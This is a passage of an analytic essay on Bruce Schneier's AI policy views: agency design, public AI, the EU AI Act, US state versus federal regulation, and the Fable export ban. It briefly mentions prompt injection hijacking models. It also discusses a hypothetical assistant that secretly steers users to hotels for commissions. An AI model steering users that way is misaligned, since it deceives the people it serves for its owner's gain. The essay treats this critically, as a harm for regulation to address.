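Both sides are right about some problems. If a hidden command in a web page can hijack an AI model, the weakness is much the same whether a hospital or a travel company uses the model, and a dozen agencies would waste effort by studying it separately. But how many tumors an AI should be allowed to miss on an X-ray is a medical question, and experts on language models have no special insight into it. This suggests that a central body should oversee the models themselves, while existing agencies oversee particular uses. The office proposed in 2018 comes closest to this, but it would have needed some power over general assistants, which fall outside every agency's sector.

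A new AI agency's jurisdiction would be difficult to define. AI Now asks whether every company that develops an AI system for its own use belongs to the AI market, which would make Walmart an AI company. A threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model would be clearer, but it would ignore how people use the model, which affects much of the risk.

When people complain that agencies are slow, Schneier usually answers that legislatures are slower. "That's the best I got," he said on the 2018 podcast. Agencies can move faster because they can apply a broadly worded law to new cases without going back to Congress, but the Supreme Court has since made this harder. For forty years, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. AI Now explains that since the *Loper Bright* ruling of June 2024, judges decide for themselves what such a law means. A 2022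 ruling also requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic and political significance. If the law creating an AI agency said only that it should make AI safe, companies could challenge one rule after another. AI Now therefore advises Congress to state the agency's authority expressly. Schneier has not specified what that authority would be.

R Street and AI Now disagree about most things, but both expect the industry to try to capture the regulator, so that the agency serves the companies it oversees. R Street argues that the leading companies would help write the first rules and could use them to burden smaller rivals. It describes senators gushing at a May 2023 hearing when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked them for regulation. AI Now points to how the FDA is funded. By a 2022 estimate, company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The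 agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines.

Congress could fund an AI agency from general taxes so that it wouldn't depend on the industry for money, but companies could still lobby. Schneier acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture in 2017 without suggesting a safeguard, and his account of American politics makes the danger look worse. In the Harvard Kennedy School interview, he explained the lack of privacy laws by saying that "the money gets what the money wants." Existing agencies face the same pressure, so the risk of capture doesn't settle whether to create a new one, but it is a good reason not to depend on a regulator alone.

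### Public AI and the breakup of monopolies

Schneier wants public AI, open to everyone and politically accountable, because a company controls its own model's output and rules can only partly change that. In the 2023 interview, he asked whether an AI run by Amazon would give people the truth about unions or Amazon's opinion of them. He wanted at least one model that no for-profit company controls, built to specifications that society chooses. His precedents were government nuclear laboratories and government medical research into drugs that companies would not find profitable.

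Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, write that a public model would set a baseline that private companies have to meet or beat to win business. Supporters of a public health insurance option hope it would put the same pressure on private insurers. Their example of a public model is Apertus, a language model that researchers at Swiss universities built on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed data. Sanders and Schneier distinguish public models from "sovereign AI", the idea that each country needs its own AI infrastructure, because a government can pay a big technology company for that infrastructure and still not control it.

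They admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but say it is far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU law. That may be enough for a school or government office that has to care about those things, but it will not draw many people away from a much more capable assistant.

Competition also works poorly against harm that customers can't see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $10 from each traveler who uses its assistant, plus a $25 commission if it steers her to a particular hotel. Steering lowers the company's earnings only if more than five in seven travelers leave for the public model, and few will leave over a payment they don't know about. The public model could also serve as a second opinion. A traveler who asked both assistants would notice the cheaper hotel that the company's assistant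 had left out, and a journalist or regulator could repeat the comparison thousands of times.

A public assistant would also have an owner, and it would hold a great deal of information about its users. Schneier has warned for years about government surveillance. On the 2018 podcast he said that "everyone wants you to have security except from them," meaning governments as well as companies. A federal assistant might secretly serve the government instead of its users. He has said that a non-profit group could run the model instead, and his essay with Nathan Sanders also allows for state governments. Several public models under different control would be safer than one.

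Schneier has also come to favor stronger measures against monopolies. In 2017 he wanted devices from different makers to work together, people to be able to take their data with them, and the internet to become less centralized. By 2026, in his list of remedies for the MIT Press round table, he was calling for the breakup of technology monopolies. Part of the case is political, since he and Sanders consider the concentration of wealth and power the most urgent risk from AI. Smaller companies would each have less money for lobbying, though they could still lobby together. But a small company can take hotel commissions as easily as a large one, so breakups would not replace public AI or rules against steering. Breakups also don't require a new agency, because the Justice Department and the FTC already enforce antitrust law.

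### Should the government own half of the AI companies?

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the *New York Times* that the government take 50% of the stock of AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and put it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The senator argued that voting shares and equal board representation would let the government block harmful decisions, and that the public would share in the gains. Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders replied a few days later in the *Guardian*. They support both aims and don't rule out the fund, but they would use taxes to share the wealth and public AI to influence the technology.

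Sanders and Schneier object mainly that ownership would give the government the same interests as the companies. Suppose a government fund owned half of a $1 trillion company, and a safety rule would cut the company's value by 4%. The rule would cost the fund $20 billion. They expect officials in that position to weaken rules, suppress competitors and promote AI where it isn't appropriate. Their argument is persuasive, and it matters even more if the same government is supposed to set up a strict new regulator.

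Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They say that Norway's fund does not seem to have made the oil companies in its portfolio greener, and that Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. But the fund buys small stakes in foreign companies, so its record is weak evidence of what an owner with half the votes could do. Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%. If dependence on oil money has weakened its climate policy, the tax is surely part of the reason, and a government that relied on a heavy AI tax might likewise regulate AI less strictly. American public pension funds, their other example, have a legal duty to seek returns, but Congress could give a new fund a different duty.

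For the tax, they point to Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centers use, and they also mention a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Either tax would rise with the use of AI, not with share prices, so it would miss much of the wealth that Senator Sanders wants to share. The companies might also pass the tax on to their customers, and the essay already criticizes the flow of money from those customers to the owners. In 2023, Schneier proposed something more direct, an "AI dividend" that companies would pay to everyone for training on human writing. He compared it to the yearly check that Alaskans receive from oil revenue, but the *Guardian* essay doesn't mention it. Alaska pays its dividend out of a state-owned fund, so a public fund could share AI wealth without holding AI stock if fees or taxes supplied the money.

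Senator Sanders also argued that the Trump administration and the owners of the AI companies were open to public ownership. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that the owners expect to gain more from favorable policy than they would give up in stock. This is a guess about motives, but a reasonable one. An energy tax would probably have to pass without the owners' support.

Public AI would also achieve only part of what the senator wanted from the board seats. A public competitor might shame OpenAI into behaving better, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Only an owner with enough votes or a regulator with the legal power to block the release could do that, and Schneier has not said whether his agency would have that power.

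## What has he said about the EU AI Act and US policy?

Schneier thinks the EU's AI Act focuses on the wrong thing, but he prefers Europe's approach to the US approach. He expects very little from Congress and has turned to the states instead.

### Whom does the AI Act regulate?

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In December 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the AI laws planned by the EU and other governments "try to regulate the AIs and not the humans behind them." He repeated the criticism in a version posted there in June 2025, a year after the Act became law. He didn't point to a particular provision either time.

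Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because the Act's duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, mentions fines for the providers of general-purpose models and a new technical standard for how organizations that provide AI manage quality. The Act does sort AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for others and leaves the rest alone. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which depend on what the models can do.

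Some of the criticism still holds, because a company's duties under the Act depend mostly on the class its system falls into, and much less on how the company makes money. Schneier worries most about AI that acts as a double agent, such as a chatbot that recommends a hotel for a secret commission. Booking a hotel isn't obviously a high-risk use, so the Act might require the chatbot's maker to do little more than tell travelers they are talking to a machine. Other European laws, such as those on consumer protection, may cover the commission. But unlike a fiduciary duty, the AI Act was not designed around conflicts of interest.

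In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a site that carries Canadian parliamentary debates, a witness described the EU AI Act as a product-safety law under which companies classify their own systems. A lower class means less work, so Schneier's usual argument about incentives implies that some companies will choose too low a class unless regulators check.

He might also have meant executives when he said "humans." In *Technology Regulation is Outdated with Bruce Schneier*, a September 2024 episode of the Easy Prey Podcast, he said that governments can change corporate behavior by jailing executives, which he favors, or by imposing fines large enough to affect the share price. This fits his 2005 objection to suing individual programmers, since executives, unlike programmers, control the security budget. But he was talking about corporate law in general and did not criticize the AI Act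 for sparing executives.

His own proposals require sorting AI systems, so sorting can't be the mistake in itself. The 2025 text includes a proposal for minimum security standards for any AI that interacts with the outside world, and a regulator would have to decide which systems do.

### Praise for Europe, and a delay

Schneier also praised the Act between his two criticisms of it. On the 2024 podcast he said that Europe sometimes overregulates but is at least trying, and he listed the AI Act among its achievements. In July 2026, Bouček (2026) asked him in *Bruce Schneier*, an interview for the Czech organization prg.ai, whether Europe was striking the right balance. He answered, "Europe is actually regulating these companies," which is hard to reconcile with the criticism that it regulates the AIs instead. But he was praising European technology law as a whole, including its privacy and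 digital markets laws, so he may still dislike the design of the AI Act.

He has become less sure that Europe's rules will spread. In 2024 he called Europe the world's regulatory superpower and wondered whether to give up on the United States and let Europe solve the problem. He recalled that IBM, where he worked at the time, had applied the EU's privacy law worldwide because that was easier than working out who was European. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a way for Europe to lead globally. By 2026 he was worried that companies would move to countries with weaker rules. A company that moved would still have to follow rules on what it sells in Europe, but moving could weaken laws that depend on where a company is based.

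The EU has postponed part of the Act. Parliament approved amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most of the other rules already apply, and the amendments added prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. Parliament's announcement highlighted a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

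The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that the EU had only given itself more time and had left the Act's excessive demands in place.

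The EU's experience suggests that a legal deadline will not speed up technical work, which could be a problem for Schneier's own proposals. He wants a standard for the integrity of AI systems, which he admits still needs fundamental research. He didn't mention the amendments in the prg.ai interview, which appeared nine days after the report of their final approval.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

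On the 2024 podcast, Schneier argued that American lawmakers can regulate technology without understanding it, as they already do with aircraft and drugs. He thought President Biden's executive order on AI was "really good" but wanted a law, which would have more force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Schneier also wanted Congress to give the board that reviews major cyber incidents the power to demand evidence. But he said he expected none of this, because the United States did not have a functioning legislature.

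By October 2025, Schneier and Nathan Sanders saw the parties dividing over AI regulation. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025) quotes them as writing that Republicans, following the Trump administration, "cast doubt on any regulation of the AI industry", while Democrats stressed consumer protection and resistance to corporate power.

The division was less clear on state laws. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the proposal failed in a nearly unanimous vote. The administration then drafted an executive order to do something similar. Reason (2025) reported that the leaked draft would create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and have the Commerce Department withhold broadband money from states whose laws conflicted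 with the president's AI plan.

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argued that because Congress had done almost nothing, the states were "the only effective policy levers we have" against the concentration of power in AI companies. They wrote that states can act quickly and try different rules, and that the results could inform a better federal policy. When Schneier reposted it on Schneier on Security, he added that Trump had signed the order hours after the essay first appeared.

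His view of public AI had also changed. In 2023 he wanted a new federal agency to run a public model, but in this essay he and Sanders wrote that they didn't trust the federal government to build or operate one. They wanted Washington to give the states money to do it instead. He may not have given up on the agency, since he and Sanders still hope for good federal policy eventually.

Sanders and Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) that the order had "neutered" the states. This overstates the order's effect. The president can order officials to sue a state or withhold money, but the state's law stands until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Eight months later, in *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) was still urging the states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted. But the threat of losing funding may deter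 a state that needs the money.

The March essay lists the harms that AI policy should address:

- people losing their jobs to machines
- the risk to the economy from concentrated investment in AI
- the growing political power of technology monopolies
- damage to journalism and education

Sanders and Schneier want the companies to "internalize" these costs, which is Schneier's old argument about externalities applied to a much longer list. The argument fits some items better than others. If an AI company's bad investments bring down a bank, people who never dealt with the company lose money, much as Dyn lost money because of other people's cameras. But a translator who loses work to a cheaper machine is harmed by competition, and the law doesn't normally make the winner pay for that. Society may still want to help her, for instance through a tax. Sanders and Schneier don't propose a way to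 measure or collect any of these costs. Their essay is mostly an appeal to candidates to take up the issue.

### Fifty sets of rules or one?

Supporters of a single federal rule say AI is a national business. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that data doesn't stop at state borders, so nearly all economic activity involving AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under federal control. It also argues that up to 50 different sets of rules could stifle useful inventions. The Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 state bills and over 160 laws, from rules on AI in hiring to Colorado's regulation of the models themselves. It fears these will end the light regulation it credits for America's lead in the internet era.

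Sanders and Schneier reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter rules in the EU. Neither comparison supports their argument much. In the United States, federal agencies approve drugs and set the main safety standards for cars, so those industries already have roughly the arrangement that the other side wants. The EU's AI Act is one law for 27 countries, so compliance with it shows that AI companies can follow a strict law, but they might still struggle with 50 different ones.

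Sanders and Schneier also point out that the industry includes some of the world's most valuable companies. Those companies could afford to comply with a patchwork of state laws, but their smaller rivals might not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state's law costs a company $200,000 a year to follow. Fifty laws would cost $10 million, which a trillion-dollar company would hardly notice and a startup with $5 million in revenue couldn't pay. A patchwork could then increase the concentration of power that Sanders and Schneier want to reduce, unless the states exempted small companies.

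The Reason Foundation also worries that large states such as California would in effect regulate the whole country. Schneier expects this too, and has welcomed it since his 2016 testimony. Whether it is good depends partly on California's rules, but even if they are good, people in Kansas can't vote for the legislators who write them.

In much of this dispute, people treat a federal rule and a federal ban on state rules as the same thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. Cruz's moratorium would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them. Sanders and Schneier have a strong case against such a ban, but their case against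 a good federal law is much weaker.

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg suggests a compromise in which Congress would set minimum rules for national security, existential safety and harms that cross borders, and states could go further. Weinberg objects even to the three-year limit on state laws in the Great American AI Act, a bill in Congress. The compromise would keep the experiments that Schneier values, and one national rule makes more sense than 50 for a danger such as an AI that helps attack power grids. But companies would still face different state rules on everything else.

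### Federal use of AI and the Fable ban

The federal government also uses AI. In April 2026 the Trump administration disclosed 3,611 current or planned uses, 70% more than were on the list from Biden's last year. They include a system to predict which new prisoners will misbehave and one to judge the suicide risk of veterans who call a crisis line. In an essay reposted on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier said that any of the programs they examined could be run responsibly, and they defended machine translation for border officers who have no interpreter available. They objected that most descriptions were only a sentence long and that the public had almost no say.

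They want federal and state agencies to assess the risks of such systems and take public comments on them. One of their models is a 2016 French law, under which people must be told when an algorithm has made an administrative decision about them and can appeal to a human. The public can also request records about the algorithm. This is more specific than anything Schneier has said about transparency for companies. A bank could give a rejected borrower the same notice and right to appeal.

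On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released an AI model called Fable, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from using it. The company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone. Lawfare reported in October that access returned on 1 July.

Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), first published in the *Guardian*, that "the government's actions won't help." He expected other leading companies to catch up within months and open-source models within a year. Developers had already got similar results from cheaper models by improving the harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. He therefore thought a ban could only provide more time. That would be useful if the world used the time to agree on what to do, but he saw no institution that could bring about such an agreement.

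Schneier may underrate the value of a short delay. Fable is a restricted version of Mythos, which Anthropic had first given only to selected organizations. By his own account, those organizations used Mythos to find and fix many flaws in their software. A head start of a few months can therefore help defenders even without a global agreement. The export ban did not give defenders a head start, because it shut them out along with everyone else.

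He proposed instead that public money go to open-source models and to harnesses that do useful work "without so much power". These would be easier to inspect than a company's secret system, but anyone could rewrite an open-source harness to restore the extra power. The essay is about a ban on one released model, and in it he doesn't take a position on government access to models before release or on proposals for all the leading companies to slow down together.

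### Does money block regulation?

Schneier mainly blames money for American inaction. "We in the US don't pass laws that money doesn't like, period," he said in 2024, and he told prg.ai much the same in 2026. In their essay on state laws, he and Sanders wrote that AI companies and their investors have spent years promoting the complaint about a patchwork, backed by growing lobbying budgets. They argued that if Washington stops the states from regulating, the companies can still lobby Washington, but state representatives can no longer do anything for their voters. A reader called eli commented under the post that the industry could then spend its money influencing one president instead of lobbying state by state.

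Public opinion gives the argument some support. Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, yet Congress still hadn't passed much. Other factors could also explain why, including the division between the parties and the dispute over state laws. Schneier doesn't trace any failed bill to donations or lobbying in these essays and interviews.

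The defeat of Cruz's moratorium counts against the stronger claim that money controls politics. The industry badly wanted the moratorium, but the vote against it was almost unanimous, and states have passed their 160 or so laws despite the industry's lobbying. A rich industry can probably block a law more easily than it can pass one, because a bill has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. That would explain why the industry could prevent federal regulation but needed an executive order to challenge the states.

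When prg.ai asked which one measure he would adopt worldwide, Schneier chose breaking up the technology monopolies. The industry could use its money to block that too. In the United States, state attorneys general can bring antitrust suits under existing law, so breakups wouldn't have to wait for Congress. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Schneier added that some remedies might require "stepping outside the confines of the market system", without explaining what he meant.
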